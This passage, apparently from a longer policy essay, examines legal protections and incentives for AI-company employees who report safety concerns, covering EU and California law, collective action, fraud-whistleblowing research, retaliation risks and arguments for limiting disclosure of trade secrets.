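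European rules go further. The EU's whistleblower directive covers former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of that Act. It can protect someone who goes public if she has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. This comes close to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, but the directive doesn't help a researcher employed in California.

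### Acting together

Employees who can't rely on whistleblower law may be safer acting as a group. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Irish Times reports that the coalition aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin urged people thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". In Gehlbach's terms, she was trying to make voice easier when many people were considering exit.

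The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. A joint complaint that a model endangers the public is harder to bring under this law, because the complaint isn't mainly about the employees' own jobs. The law is more likely to protect employees who ask for better exit terms, or for a rule that nobody has to work on a model whose tests were skipped. It also excludes supervisors and managers, who often know the most about a broken promise. The signatories of the July statement on pacing AI included Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, according to Fortune (2026), and the law probably wouldn't cover people that senior.

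A union could try to win a power like that of mine safety committees, which can close a dangerous section of a mine. However, American employers only have to bargain over pay and working conditions, and can usually refuse to discuss what they sell. If a coalition spanning several companies demands a slowdown, leaders who sympathise may still say that their lawyers won't allow it, because AI companies fear that agreeing with one another to slow down would break antitrust law.

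### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

The best evidence on whether employees reveal wrongdoing comes from research on financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, about as many as auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%) combined, even though auditors and the SEC are paid to look for fraud.

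Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where companies bill the government heavily, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, and false bills may be easier for ordinary staff to spot, but the gap is large. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

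A similar reward would be worth much less under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A 30% share would be at most $300,000. That would only just cover what the engineer in the earlier example would lose on her shares, not counting anything the chief executive offered her to stay quiet.

Employees who speak up also risk their jobs. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was fired, left under pressure or had their job significantly changed. This figure probably overstates the risk of raising a concern, because it leaves out people who stayed anonymous and those whose managers quietly fixed the problem. It may be a fair guide to the risk of being publicly identified as the source.

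AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and warns that using internal channels may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't establish that, because if 90% of all whistleblowers go to their managers first, they would make up about 90% of retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than any other kind. But a manager can't punish someone for a report he doesn't know about, which is a good reason to make the internal channel anonymous.

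### The case against broad disclosure rights

An employee who reveals that a company skipped a safety test may also reveal how to get past its safeguards. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and cites its technology's implications for national security as a reason to prohibit revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. Staff acting in good faith may misjudge which details are dangerous, and a document can't be made secret again once it has leaked.

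Companies also have to guard against spies. In September 2026 two senators introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report on how they prevent insider threats, and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any incident that poses an acute national security risk (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026)). When someone copies confidential files, the company can't tell at first whether she is a thief or a whistleblower. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents out of its systems as theft "unless protected by law", so an employee there has to judge correctly whether the law protects her before she copies anything.

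Broad rights to publish could leave staff knowing less. A leader who expects that any employee could publish what they know may tell fewer people about test results, and in Tirole's model a secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it.

These arguments are strongest against leaks to the press and much weaker against confidential reports to the government. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted most of these arguments. They agreed to protect trade secrets and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, to use it first. SB 53 keeps reports confidential and requires the attorney general to consider security before passing them to other officials.

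The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make them change course. A researcher could therefore follow every rule and convince the officials that she was right, and the company could still release the model. If she then went public, the law might protect her in Europe, but in California she would risk losing her job and being sued.
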